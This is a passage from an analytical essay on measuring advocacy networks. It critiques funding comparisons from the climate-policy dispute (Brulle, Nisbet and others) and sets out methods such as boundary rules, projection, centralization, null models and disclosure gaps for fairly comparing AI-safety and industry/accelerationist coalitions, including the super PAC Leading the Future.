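Neither Brulle nor Farrell maps the environmental movement in any of these papers. They hardly needed to, since they wanted to know who was behind organised denial, and one can describe an organisation without describing its opponents.

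In *The growth of climate change misinformation in US philanthropy*, Farrell (2019) examined how far the network of groups opposing climate policy had entered mainstream philanthropy. His test case was the Philanthropy Roundtable, a moderately right-leaning association of donors. He used software to extract every name from 131 of its events and more than three million words of its publications, then matched the names against 3,532 people and 116 organisations from the opposition network. The number of matches grew over twenty years, and groups with ExxonMobil or Koch money had more of them. He says he did not examine left-leaning philanthropy because earlier research had found no liberal institutions spreading doubt about climate science.

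This is reasonable for a study of misinformation, but readers can't tell from Farrell's figures whether climate sceptics were unusually well integrated with conservative donors, or about as well integrated as environmentalists are with liberal ones. Farrell also criticises people on the left for lumping all right-leaning philanthropy together, as if every foundation had the same relationship to climate denial. Donors who appear on a chart of effective altruists make much the same complaint.

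Brulle and colleagues go beyond their data when they contrast the "very tight network" of conservative organisations with the "very loose and disconnected network" of progressive ones. All 49,354 grants they collected went to the conservative side, and they take their description of the progressives from a 2010 article by the organisation scholar Stephen Barley.

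## What happened when both sides of the climate dispute were measured?

In 2013 Drexel University described Brulle's study of the groups opposing climate policy as the first part of a three-part project. He planned to study the environmental movement next, and then compare the funding of organisations on both sides. He co-wrote an article in 2017 about how foundations fund environmental groups, but the final comparison does not seem to have been published. His 2018 study included figures for both sides, but they were for lobbying rather than grants.

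Someone else had already tried the comparison two years before Brulle announced his plan, and Brulle had been one of the reviewers.

### Who spent more on the climate bill?

A bill to create a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit, passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 and died in the Senate the following year. Many environmentalists blamed their opponents' wealth. For *Climate Shift* (2011), Matthew Nisbet, who taught communication at American University in Washington, examined 2009 tax returns and annual reports from the main environmental groups and from the think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that fought the bill.

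The environmental groups took in $1.7 billion that year, and their opponents took in $907 million. Nisbet estimated that the environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy, while their opponents spent $259 million. He concluded that the movement "appears to have narrowed the financial gap". His university's press release made a less careful claim in its title, *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011).

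The revenue figures come from public filings, but the climate figures depend heavily on guesswork. Few of the opposing groups report what they spend on each issue, so Nisbet assigned each a percentage for climate. He put most conservative think tanks at 10%, the US Chamber of Commerce at 25%, the American Petroleum Institute at 50% and a coal industry coalition at 100%. If the Petroleum Institute's share were 100% and the Chamber's 50%, the opponents' total would rise to about $409 million, enough to put them ahead. Those shares are probably too high, but the filings don't rule them out.

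He had better data for the many environmental groups that publish their climate spending, but he also used a flat 10% for conservation charities. Thomas Webler, a social scientist, checked the largest of these, the World Wildlife Fund, for Grist (2011). The 10% rule put its climate and energy spending at about $22 million. When Webler subtracted field conservation and work on the wildlife trade, only about $20 million was left for public education on all subjects.

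American law also restricts how groups can use the money. Most environmental groups are charities, which Nisbet says can usually spend no more than $1 million a year on direct lobbying. Trade associations have no such limit. By his figures, organisations free to lobby without limit accounted for 19% of the environmental side's climate spending and 85% of the opponents'. That is about $75 million against $220 million, so the opponents lead by almost three to one. (Charities may still pay for "general education", including advertisements in favour of a cap on emissions, so the rest of their money was far from useless.)

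The widest disagreement was over lobbying. Nisbet counted roughly equal spending on the two sides, $229 million by the bill's supporters and $272 million by its opponents. But environmental groups spent only $12.8 million of the $229 million. Most of the rest came from companies such as General Electric, BP and Walmart, which had joined an alliance with environmental groups or publicly backed cap and trade. Nisbet included everything these companies spent on lobbying, even on subjects other than climate.

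Brulle called this an "extremely dubious assumption". The climate blogger Joseph Romm wrote in Grist (2011) that Brulle withdrew his name as a reviewer and returned his fee when he saw the finished report. Time pointed out that the reviewers had not been asked to endorse the findings, but Brulle said the data contradicted the summary. Romm supported the bill and wrote about Nisbet with open contempt, so his recount needs checking too.

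Removing the allied companies changes the lobbying figures to $272 million against $12.8 million, or 21 to 1. But this corrects only one side. The $272 million also includes whole lobbying budgets, with $144 million from the Chamber of Commerce alone. The Chamber's figure includes advertising, and the Chamber was also fighting health care legislation that year. Grist concedes that the opponents' total is probably inflated and prefers a ratio of eight to one, from a separate count of the oil and gas industry against environmental groups.

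A fairer test applies one rule to both lists. Leaving out individual companies but keeping nonprofits and trade associations gives about $38 million for the supporters and $176 million for the opponents. Leaving out only the Chamber from Nisbet's count puts the supporters ahead by 1.8 to 1.

The table shows how far the answer moves. All the rows use Nisbet's figures, and some of the ratios are new calculations from them.

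| What is counted | Supporters | Opponents | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2009 | $1.7 billion | $907 million | Supporters, 1.8 to 1 |
| Estimated climate and energy spending, 2009 | $394 million | $259 million | Supporters, 1.5 to 1 |
| The part of that spending free of lobbying limits | $75 million | $220 million | Opponents, 2.9 to 1 |
| All lobbying, with allied companies | $229 million | $272 million | Opponents, 1.2 to 1 |
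| All lobbying, no companies on either side | $38 million | $176 million | Opponents, 4.7 to 1 |
| All lobbying, companies on the opposing side only | $12.8 million | $272 million | Opponents, 21 to 1 |
| Advertising, 2009 | $47.7 million | $167 million | Opponents, 3.5 to 1 |
| Independent election spending, 2010 | $7.2 million | $73 million | Opponents, 10 to 1 |

Nisbet cited data from the website MapLight in which interest groups supporting the House bill had given members of Congress nearly nine times as much as those opposing it, $35 million against $4 million. Kristen Bartoloni of the Center for American Progress Action Fund found that the data left out 15 of the 18 organisations Nisbet had listed as prominent opponents, including ExxonMobil and Koch Industries. Her recount for the 2010 election cycle, which Grist published, reversed the result, with opponents giving nearly nine times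 as much as supporters. Her employer had campaigned for the bill, and she seems to have sorted donors by industry, which would count any oil company that supported cap and trade as an opponent.

In Pacific Standard's *Placing the Blame for Death of Cap-and-Trade*, Nisbet defended his work by saying he had tried to measure the resources each side had available, not the money it spent on the bill. He also asked how the movement could depend on companies in the future if they did not contribute even after environmental groups had spent three years bringing them into an alliance. That is a reasonable point about strategy, but if his lobbying totals measure available resources, they measure something different from what the press release described. The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion figure has a similar weakness.

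### A partial comparison of grants

Nisbet also came closest to making the comparison of foundation money that Brulle had planned. He examined 1,248 grants on climate and energy, worth $368 million, from nine foundations between 2008 and 2010. He wrote that these foundations had spent more than ten times as much as the Koch brothers, whose foundations gave conservative organisations $31.3 million between 2005 and 2009.

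The twelve-to-one ratio compares nine foundations with one family, over periods of different lengths. The 140 foundations Brulle studied gave groups opposing climate policy $558 million over eight years, or about $70 million a year. The nine Nisbet studied gave about $123 million a year, which makes the ratio less than two to one. The gap in money meant for climate work was surely wider, because Brulle counted all grants to conservative think tanks, whatever their purpose.

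The same figures suggest, roughly, that funding was more concentrated on the conservative side. Seven organisations received half of the grant money in Brulle's later and larger study, whereas 25 received nearly half of Nisbet's $368 million. But Nisbet chose his nine foundations because they had sponsored or followed the same strategy document, *Design to Win*, so his sample can't show how concentrated or coordinated environmental donors are in general.

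### Ten to one, by sector

Seven years after the quarrel over Nisbet's report, *The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018) estimated spending on climate lobbying without counting whole budgets. Brulle searched federal lobbying reports for twelve terms, such as "greenhouse", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 that used them. For each economic sector and year, he calculated the share of reports that used these terms and counted the same share of the sector's spending as climate lobbying. Like his team's later estimate from web documents, this method assumes that every item costs the same.

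Brulle's total for climate lobbying from 2000 to 2016 was more than $2 billion, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying. Spending peaked at $362 million in 2009, when the House passed its climate bill. Nisbet's lobbying totals for the two sides that year add up to $501 million, even though he counted only prominent supporters and opponents and Brulle counted every sector. The difference gives some idea of how much lobbying on other subjects Nisbet included.

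Brulle found that business associations, electric utilities, fossil fuel companies and the transport sector together outspent environmental organisations and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. He warns against reading this as opponents outspending supporters, because sectors were divided internally. Earlier research had found that utilities with a lot of natural gas lobbied for the 2009 bill, while those with a lot of coal lobbied against it. Some companies belonged to a coalition on each side.

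This matters a great deal for the ratio because utilities spent the most, $554 million, and nobody has sorted that money by position. If half of it had supported climate legislation, the ratio would drop to between two and three to one. Opponents would still have outspent supporters, but by far less than ten to one.

Brulle also points out that the House passed the bill despite the imbalance. He cites a study of 98 policy issues by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, which found that the resources each side put into lobbying had few consistent effects on who won. Nisbet cites the same research. So the two men disagreed about which side had more money, but neither thought money alone decided the outcome.

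### Who turns up, and who pays

Trevor Culhane, Galen Hall and Timmons Roberts of Brown University avoided some of the problems with sectors by looking at what organisations did in state legislatures. For the Climate and Development Lab's *Who's Delaying Climate Action in Massachusetts*, they collected 1,187 pieces of testimony and 4,072 lobbying records on climate and clean energy bills. Testimony in committee favoured climate action by nine to one, but opponents outspent clean energy advocates on lobbying by 3.5 to one.

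Both figures describe the same dispute in the same state. A researcher who had only the hearings would conclude that climate advocates dominated the legislature, but would conclude the opposite from the lobbying records alone. The figures probably differ because almost anyone can testify, while keeping a professional lobbyist at the state house takes money.

The team found four separate industry coalitions lobbying against environmentalists, so even the opposing side was not one bloc. It also found that renewable energy groups kept to their own narrow interests, which casts some doubt on Brulle's decision to group them with environmental organisations.

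The Climate and Development Lab has since extended the work to a database covering 17 states. It defines a coalition as a set of organisations that often lobby together, whether or not they share a donor or director. Two companies may oppose the same bills for years without contacting each other, and groups funded by the same foundation may rarely lobby on the same bill. A map of joint lobbying could therefore show quite different coalitions from a map of grants among the same organisations.

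### Which side was more tightly connected?

The figures so far all measure money or activity, but the claim about a "dense network" is about ties. The best American evidence on ties comes from surveys that include people on both sides. In *Shifting echo chambers in US climate policy networks*, Jasny, Dewey and colleagues (2018) used records of congressional hearings, lobbying and international negotiations to list 88 of the organisations and officials most active in federal climate policy. In 2016 they asked each one which of the others it relied on for expert scientific information. They counted a tie whenever one named another as a source. They had 49 usable respondents and compared the results with a similar survey from 2010.

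They were looking for echo chambers, which they define as cases where A passes information to C both directly and through B, and all three hold the same view on a policy. In 2016 they found 396 of these around President Obama's Clean Power Plan, a set of limits on emissions from power plants. All but three were among respondents who strongly agreed that every state should carry out the plan, and none involved a business.

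The higher number of echo chambers among the plan's supporters does not by itself show that they were more tightly connected, because a larger group contains many more possible trios. Ten organisations contain 120 trios and twenty contain 1,140, so the larger group has more than nine times as many chances to form an echo chamber. More respondents strongly supported the plan than held any other view, so they would have had more echo chambers even if both camps were equally densely connected.

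Jasny and colleagues partly dealt with this by using a statistical model that simulates thousands of networks with similar basic features. In one worked example, two businesses had a 52.5% chance of being tied if the tie completed an echo chamber around the plan, compared with 43% if it completed the same triangle without the shared view. This is good evidence that agreement shaped who listened to whom, but it doesn't show that one camp was denser than the other.

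The result also depended on which policy the researchers asked about. In 2010, when Congress was debating climate legislation, the significant echo chambers concerned a binding international treaty and occurred among both opponents and supporters. By 2016 that pattern had almost disappeared. Nineteen organisations answered both surveys, and of the 14 treaty echo chambers among them in 2010, only one remained unchanged in 2016.

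The paper gives no density for either camp, and no centralization score, which would show how far the ties run through one or a few organisations. It does contain enough to work out a density for those nineteen taken together. Because A can name B without B naming A, there are 19 × 18 = 342 possible ties. The organisations had 95 in 2010, then dropped 41 and added 63, which leaves 117 in 2016:

density in 2010 = 95 / 342 ≈ 0.28

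density in 2016 = 117 / 342 ≈ 0.34

These values are high for a group that includes both sides of a bitter dispute, probably because only the most active organisations qualified twice. The full data are public, so anyone could split the respondents by their views and calculate a density for each camp, but with 49 respondents, few of them congressional offices, the result would be fragile.

Even the division into two sides is open to question. *Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States* used 1,410 statements from three national newspapers to group organisations by the beliefs they expressed. It found three coalitions, centred on the economy, ecology and science. They differed over whether humans are changing the climate, whether ecology should come before the economy, and whether government should regulate. They did not divide over cap and trade, the policy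 Nisbet had used to sort everyone into two sides.

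## What would a fair comparison of the two AI networks require?

Nisbet divided the climate dispute by asking who supported cap and trade, and a different question would have given him different sides. Anyone who maps the AI dispute also has to choose a dividing question before counting ties. Later choices, such as what counts as one organisation and how to treat hidden money, can also change which side looks denser. The comparison is fair only if the researcher makes every choice the same way for both networks, preferably in writing and before seeing the results.

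### Who belongs on each map?

A boundary rule is the stated test for which organisations count as part of a network. *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains* (Nowell, Velez and colleagues, 2018) warns that network measures are "highly sensitive to boundary decisions", because the findings directly reflect who the researcher counted as a member.

Marin and Wellman (2011), in *Social Network Analysis*, describe three common rules for deciding whom to include in a network. A researcher can include people who hold certain formal positions, such as members of a professional association, or people who took part in certain events. The third rule is to start with a few obvious members, add everyone who has a tie to them, and repeat the process with the people added.

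Following ties like this is a natural way to investigate a funder but a poor way to test whether a network is dense. Every organisation after the first joins the map through at least one tie, so n organisations have at least n − 1 ties and the density cannot fall below 2/n. Choosing members by a shared funder is worse, because every pair then shares a donor and projection turns each shared donor into a tie. A map of the groups that Coefficient Giving funds would therefore have a density of 1 whatever the groups are like, as would a map of the groups that Andreessen Horowitz funds.

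A rule based on policy avoids this, because an organisation can take a position without having a tie to anyone else who takes it. Two tests fit the networks compared here:

- An organisation belongs to the AI safety network if it has publicly asked for binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- An organisation belongs to the industry and accelerationist network if it has publicly asked Congress to override state AI laws that are stricter than federal law.

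The rosters could start with the signatories of two open letters from 2026. In the January letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and its allies asked Congress to temporarily override, or "preempt", certain state AI laws while it worked out a national framework. The 43 signatories include the think tank R Street, the trade groups NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), and Build American AI.

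In a September letter, 20 organisations and five individuals asked Senate leaders for enforceable safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter and signed it along with Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports. The signatories also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law.

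Opposition to an override would not work as the test for who belongs to the AI safety network. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* describes a letter against a ban on state AI laws, whose signatories include Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and groups of parents and environmentalists. Many of the signatories may have no view on advanced AI. Including them all would make the network look enormous and probably very sparse, because 250 organisations have 31,125 possible ties, compared with 190 for the 20 that signed the September letter.

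The test for the industry side also needs care, because people now use "preemption" for two different policies. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports on the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with a clause barring states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force.

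An organisation that endorsed the July bill therefore accepted a limit on the states, but one that endorses the November version may not have done so. In May, a coalition had already urged Trahan to refuse any deal with Obernolte that would preempt state AI laws, according to a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026). A roster should record the date of each position and the version of the bill it concerns. Some groups will want both binding standards and a federal override, and they should appear on both maps.

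A letter is also an imperfect roster because who signs it depends partly on who organized it. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* credits Americans for Prosperity with leading the January effort. Organizers tend to approach groups they already know, so the 43 names are partly a list of Americans for Prosperity's contacts. The September letter would have the same problem if one group recruited its signatories.

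The remedy is to add organisations that took the same position elsewhere, in testimony, comments on bills or their own publications. CCIA, for example, would qualify without the January letter because its chief economist has published an estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

Signing the same letter should not count as a tie. Otherwise the 43 signatories would start with all 903 possible ties and the 20 with all 190, giving both networks a density of 1 before any grants were examined. Marin and Wellman note that shared group membership is the only kind of similarity that network analysts often treat as a relation, so shared opinions don't qualify.

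### Donors and companies with ties to both sides

Coefficient Giving, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic signed neither letter, but as donors they do not need to have a side. In a two-mode network, the organisations that pass a test are one kind of node and their donors are the other, so the same rule includes a foundation and a venture capital firm. A donor that gives to both networks appears on both maps, and each map shows only the donor's gifts to that network.

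Marin and Wellman advise against sorting people into mutually exclusive groups, because this hides the ties between groups. OpenAI, for example, received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and its co-founder Greg Brockman later helped start Leading the Future. A researcher who put the company in only one network would have to ignore one of these ties.

Brockman's donation also raises the question of whether to count a person's donations as their employer's. Either answer is defensible if it applies to everyone. If Brockman's gift counts as OpenAI's, then gifts from Anthropic's employees to candidates who favour regulation count as Anthropic's. The simplest approach is to record the actual giver, then repeat the analysis with employees and employers combined. In the climate dispute, Nisbet's lobbying ratio went from 1.2:1 to 21:1 with a different treatment of companies that had joined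 the environmentalists' side, so a result that holds under only one treatment is weak.

A fair comparison also needs a rule for general-purpose organisations. Consumer Reports and R Street both work on many subjects, and most of their income has nothing to do with AI. Brulle and colleagues made an adjustment based on the subjects of each group's documents. The same method would suit the money on an AI map, but a shared director is a tie however much of the work concerns AI.

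Both maps must also cover the same years. Open Philanthropy made AI-related grants long before Leading the Future existed. Pooling every grant on record would give the older network more ties because it has had more time to form them.

### One organisation or several?

American political groups often consist of several legal entities. A charity may set up a 501(c)(4) to lobby, and the 501(c)(4) may set up a super PAC to spend on elections, often with some of the same people at each. Three names on the September letter end in "Action" or "Action Fund", which usually indicates the political arm of a charity. In the January letter, Americans for Prosperity, the LIBRE Initiative and Concerned Veterans for America sign as three organisations, with no explanation of how they are related.

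Counting arms separately can create density out of nothing. Imagine four organisations that have no ties to one another. Their density is 0. If each has three arms, and the arms of each organisation have ties to one another, the map shows 12 nodes and 12 ties. There are 66 possible ties, so the density is 12/66, or 0.18. With g organisations of a arms each, the general result is

density from internal ties alone = (a − 1) / (ga − 1).

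The effect is larger when the arms share outside contacts. Suppose two of these organisations share a director who sits on the boards of all three arms of each. They have one tie if each organisation is counted as a whole, but nine if the arms are counted separately, in addition to the ties inside each organisation.

Splitting can also lower density. If all four organisations had ties to one another, but only through their charities, counting the arms separately would lower the density from 1 to 18/66, or 0.27. But splitting inflates density in sparse networks, as large political networks usually are.

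Election law offers a possible test for when to merge organizations. The Federal Election Commission treats committees as one for contribution limits if they are "established, financed, maintained or controlled by the same person, organization or group" (*Affiliation and contribution limits*). Most of this test would transfer well to charities and advocacy groups, but "financed" would have to be dropped. Common control is a better test than common funding. If funding counted, thirty separate charities paid for by one foundation would become a single node, and the map could no longer show their dependence on the foundation.

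Merging too much also distorts the result, especially when the ties come from matching people's names. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) examined what happens when a computer identifies scientists by surname and initials, which merges different people who share them. The number of ties hardly changed, but the network had fewer nodes, so its density rose by 15% to 48% on average, depending on how the computer used the initials.

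Researchers cannot assume that errors in extracting memberships from text push density in a known direction. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025) compared simulated errors with the real mistakes that extraction software makes. The usual simulations consistently overstated density as accuracy fell, but the real mistakes did not. There is therefore no standard correction to apply afterwards, and someone has to check the names in both networks by hand.

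### Larger networks look sparser

Even with perfect data, density is hard to compare between networks of different sizes. Take a hub-and-spoke network, in which one funder has a tie to every other node and the others have none among themselves. With n nodes it has n − 1 ties, and putting this into the density formula gives

density = 2(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)) = 2/n.

If a funder is linked to each of its grantees and the grantees aren't linked to each other, the network's density is 0.50 with four nodes, 0.40 with five and 0.02 with a hundred. A funder that takes on more grantees makes its network less dense by this measure, even as more groups depend on it.

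A difference in size alone could make one network denser than the other. If every signatory of the two letters worked with five others on its own side, the 20 signatories of the September letter would have a density of 5/19, or 0.26, and the 43 signatories of the January letter would have a density of 5/42, or 0.12. AI safety would look more than twice as dense, although its members had no more partners than their opponents did. A fair comparison should therefore also report the average number of ties per organisation, which would be five in both networks.

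Cutting the larger roster to 20 at random doesn't help. Each pair has the same chance of remaining, so the density stays about the same on average, while each organisation loses more than half of its partners.

Network size affects other common measures besides density. In *Empirical Reference Distributions for Networks of Different Size*, Smith, Calder and Browning (2015) used six statistical models to generate 200 networks at each of nine sizes, from 20 to 100 nodes. Even when the same model had produced the networks, common measures changed with size, including versions meant to adjust for it. Comparing each network with random ones of the same size worked better but was still sometimes misleading. They proposed comparing each network with simulated networks that reproduce some of the structure seen in the real ones. *Self-similar scaling of density in complex real-world networks* (2011)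 also found a power-law relationship between density and size in real networks.

*Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) applied the same measures to two groups working on technical standards for AI agents. One was an open community around the Ethereum blockchain, with 142 contributions in the data, and the other was a project started by Google, with 4,181. Participation was similarly unequal in both, but ties based on shared opinions were denser in the Ethereum community. That difference may be real, but it could also arise because smaller groups tend to have denser networks and because the Ethereum discussion was mostly about one topic, which makes shared opinions easier to find.

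### What projection does to a big funder

Projection has the opposite effect to size. When one funder has twenty grantees, projection links each of them to all the others, producing 190 ties.

If five funders had made the same twenty grants, four each, projection would produce only 5 × 6 = 30 ties. The density would be 0.16 instead of the 1 produced by a single funder, even though the number of groups is the same and the groups may never have met in either case. Projection therefore makes concentrated funding look like contact between grantees, and critics who cite both the map's density and the dominant funder are counting the same fact twice.

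Centralization, the extent to which ties run through one or a few nodes, measures the funder's position more directly. Smith and colleagues use a formula from the sociologist Linton Freeman, which adds up how far each node falls short of the best-connected one and can be divided by the largest total possible. For the number of ties it becomes

centralization = the sum of (d_max − d_i) over all nodes / ((n − 1)(n − 2)),

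where d_i is a node's number of ties and d_max is the highest number that any node has. In a hub-and-spoke network of five, the funder has four ties and each grantee has one. Each grantee falls short by 3, which makes 12 in total. The bottom of the fraction is 4 × 3 = 12, so the centralization is 1, the maximum.

| Network | Nodes | Ties | Density | Centralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, 3 grantees | 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 |
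| One funder, 4 grantees | 5 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 |
| One funder, 20 grantees | 21 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| The same 20 grantees after projection | 20 | 190 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 grantees of five funders, four each, after projection | 20 | 30 | 0.16 | 0 |

If a network has one funder and twenty grantees, projecting it onto the grantees raises the density from 0.10 to 1 and lowers the centralization from 1 to 0, so the map no longer shows the funder's dominance. Anyone who publishes a projected density should also publish the measures for the original two-mode network.

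Neither measure accounts for the amount of money involved. Funder concentration does, and it is commonly calculated either as the share of the money that comes from the largest donors or as the sum of every donor's squared share. These two methods can rank two networks in opposite order. Suppose one donor gives 60% of the first network's money and forty others give 1% each. The ten largest donors supply 69%, and the sum of squares is 0.36 + 40 × 0.0001 = 0.364. If ten donors each give 10% of the second network's money, the ten largest supply all of it, but the sum of squares is only 0.10.

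The network of ten equal donors is more concentrated by top-ten share but much less concentrated by the sum of squares. The sum of squares is closer to what people mean when they say AI safety depends on a single foundation, because one dominant donor raises it far more than several middling ones do. It also barely changes when thousands of tiny donors are added.

### Comparing the ties with chance

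Two groups may share a donor because they are close allies, or because the donor funds almost everyone. A null model, which is a set of random networks with the same basic totals as the real one, helps tell these cases apart by showing how much overlap would arise by chance. For grants, the most useful version shuffles who funds whom while keeping each donor's number of grantees and each group's number of donors the same.

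In a small example, two donors each fund groups A and B, and two other donors each fund groups C and D. These grants can be arranged in 90 ways without changing how many groups each donor funds or how many donors each group has. In 72 of them, four pairs of groups share one donor each. In the other 18, two pairs share two donors each, as in this example. A and B share both of their donors in only 6 of the 90, or about 7%, which is suggestive but not rare enough to rule out chance.

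The density of the projected network is lower than expected by chance. Two of the six possible ties exist, which gives a density of 0.33, compared with an average of 0.60 over the 90 arrangements. A network made of tight cliques can have a low density because when the same two groups share several donors, fewer shared donors are left to link other groups.

If a large foundation also funds all four groups, every pair has a donor in common and the density rises to 1. The density is also 1 in all 90 random arrangements, because a foundation that funds every group can distribute its grants in only one way. A and B now share three donors, which happens in the same 6 arrangements as before. The null model therefore accounts for the foundation's effect, but the overlap between A and B still needs another explanation.

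For the same reason, the null model cannot show whether a network depends too much on one funder. It takes the foundation's reach as given, so a network in which one donor pays for everything would look ordinary. The null model is suited to testing whether particular groups are unusually close, but the claim that a few people pay for them is better tested by measuring funder concentration.

With more groups there are too many arrangements to list, so researchers have a computer draw a random sample. The instructions for *backbone* (2019), a software package for this purpose, use the US Senate as an example. Senators Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren had co-sponsored 98 bills together. In 1,000 random networks that kept each senator's real number of bills and each bill's real number of sponsors, the two usually had significantly fewer bills in common. Their tie therefore reflects more than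 the large number of bills each of them sponsored.

Testing every pair also produces false positives. Twenty organisations form 190 pairs, so with a 5% threshold nine or ten would look unusual by chance alone. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (Catalano and Mantegna, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the threshold by the number of pairs. For 190 pairs, the corrected threshold is about 0.00026, and measuring a probability that small takes at least 3,800 random networks. With 43 organisations it takes about 18,000. Each pair in a larger network therefore has to meet a stricter threshold, which could make that network look less clustered than a smaller one.

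The choice of null model also matters. Catalano and Mantegna compared four on data about genomes, trade and food, and found that they often disagreed about which ties were significant. The simplest treats every donor as equally likely to fund a given group. If one foundation makes most of the grants and the network is otherwise sparse, this model will predict too little overlap and make ordinary co-funding look suspicious. Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021), in *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model*, tested four faster substitutes for the shuffling method. They recommend one that matches the totals on average rather than exactly, but only for networks too large to shuffle. Networks of 20 or 43 organisations are small enough to shuffle.

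### What the public record leaves out

A researcher can apply all of these measures only to ties they can see, and American law makes some ties much easier to see than others. Private foundations publish tax returns that list their grants, and they must also disclose their contributors, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. Political organisations such as super PACs must name their donors too. Most other tax-exempt groups don't have to name theirs publicly, according to a related IRS page.

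Under rules that the Treasury made final in May 2020, 501(c)(4)s and trade associations no longer have to give the tax authorities the names of their large contributors, only the size of the contributions, according to Inside Political Law (2020). They must keep the names in their own records in case of an examination, but even a leak of their tax returns might not reveal who funds them.

Companies also need to disclose little about their payments to trade associations, and they can keep their gifts to think tanks and nonprofits secret (Mullins 2025, *Corporations Are Doing Better Than You Might Think At Disclosing Political Spending*). Some disclose anyway. The Center for Political Accountability's *Maintaining an Ethical Compass in Turbulent Times* (2026) counts more than $2.5 billion in political spending that public companies have reported since 2015, and calls this "a floor, not a ceiling".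 That total would not include Andreessen Horowitz, which is not a public company.

Lobbying is more visible than payments to nonprofits. An organisation must register once its in-house lobbying costs more than $16,000 a quarter, according to the U.S. House's *Notices and Announcements*. It then has to list the issues and specific actions it lobbied on and give a good-faith estimate of the total cost, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in a briefing. But the estimate is a single total for all issues, which made Nisbet's lobbying figures so hard to interpret.

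Dues are even harder to trace. Under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009), a company had to find out what part of its trade association dues went to lobbying and include that amount in its own lobbying total. The total does not show dues separately, and the association may report the same money again. Under the U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), some backers are named if they contribute more than $5,000 to someone else's lobbying and actively participate in it, but occasional comments on strategy do not count as active participation. A member that pays its dues and leaves the lobbying to the association's staff could easily go unnamed.

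Missing gifts distort the network more after projection, which ties two groups together if they share a donor, because a tie appears only when both gifts are public. Suppose a foundation and a company each fund twenty groups. All of the foundation's grants are public, but only five of the company's gifts are. Projection gives the foundation's grantees 190 ties and the company's 10. The two networks are identical, but the company's appears to have about a twentieth as many ties because only a quarter of its gifts are public.

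Trade associations show the same effect in the climate research. They rely largely on members' dues, so a map of foundation grants would show the US Chamber of Commerce with few ties or none, even though Nisbet counted $144 million in lobbying by the Chamber for 2009. Even among the 128 charities and 501(c)(4)s that Brulle and colleagues studied, the team could trace no grants to 12, though those groups may still have had large donors.

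The AI safety network has hidden money too, including some of what Public First Action receives. Leading the Future has to name its contributors, so a map of election money could show the industry side more clearly. But the case against the AI safety network rests mainly on foundation grants, and technology companies have little need for foundations, so a map based on grants will usually show more of philanthropy than of industry.

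A fair comparison also needs to account for unknown donors. If Brulle and colleagues had treated all the anonymous money in their full data set as a single donor, as they did in their diagram, projection would have linked all 128 organisations to one another and created 8,128 ties. Leaving the anonymous money out would limit the concentration figure to the 26% of contributions with a known source. The comparison should therefore report concentration as a range. The sum of squared shares for all contributions would be close to zero if thousands of people gave the other 74%, and at least 0.74², or 0.55, if one person gave it all.

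Comparing ties that are equally public on both sides avoids much of this uncertainty. Charities, 501(c)(4)s and trade associations all list their directors on their tax returns, so a researcher can map shared directors the same way for a think tank and an industry lobby. Super PAC donors and lobbying on the same bill are also on record for both networks. For grants and gifts, a fair comparison would report the untraceable share of each side's income next to its network's density, so readers can see how much of each network the researcher could map.

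## Who pays for the super PACs that oppose AI regulation?

Super PACs must name their donors, so they are the easiest part of the industry and accelerationist network to trace. The largest is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Its filings list the donors, the date of each donation, and the committees that received the money. The money can then be traced to two companies in Delaware, but the filings don't show whom those companies paid.

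### One national rule

Leading the Future introduced itself in a press release as "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators" that would support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" (quoted in Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, explained the firm's support in a post on X. "If we don't have the right policies, we risk ceding the future of AI," he wrote, and with it America's economic strength and national security (Fortune, 2025).

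The group pushes hardest for a single national framework. Federal rules would override stricter state ones on matters such as consumer protection and liability, according to *Leading the Future*, Citation Needed's tally of the network's filings. The group has said that it supports common-sense rules to protect children and improve privacy. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, opposes state regulation and has urged Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 framework, which would preempt state AI laws, according to Common Dreams.

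Critics doubt that the group wants national rules. *Move over crypto bros the AI PACs are here*, in Gizmodo, questions whether the framework was just an excuse to stop states from acting while Washington did nothing. The best evidence for this is the backers' earlier position. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules that would not have put federal rules in their place. It passed the House as part of a budget bill and died in the Senate. Build American AI's support for the White House framework is some evidence that the group does want national rules. But a group can sincerely want one national rule and also want it to be weak, so the question of sincerity has limited importance.

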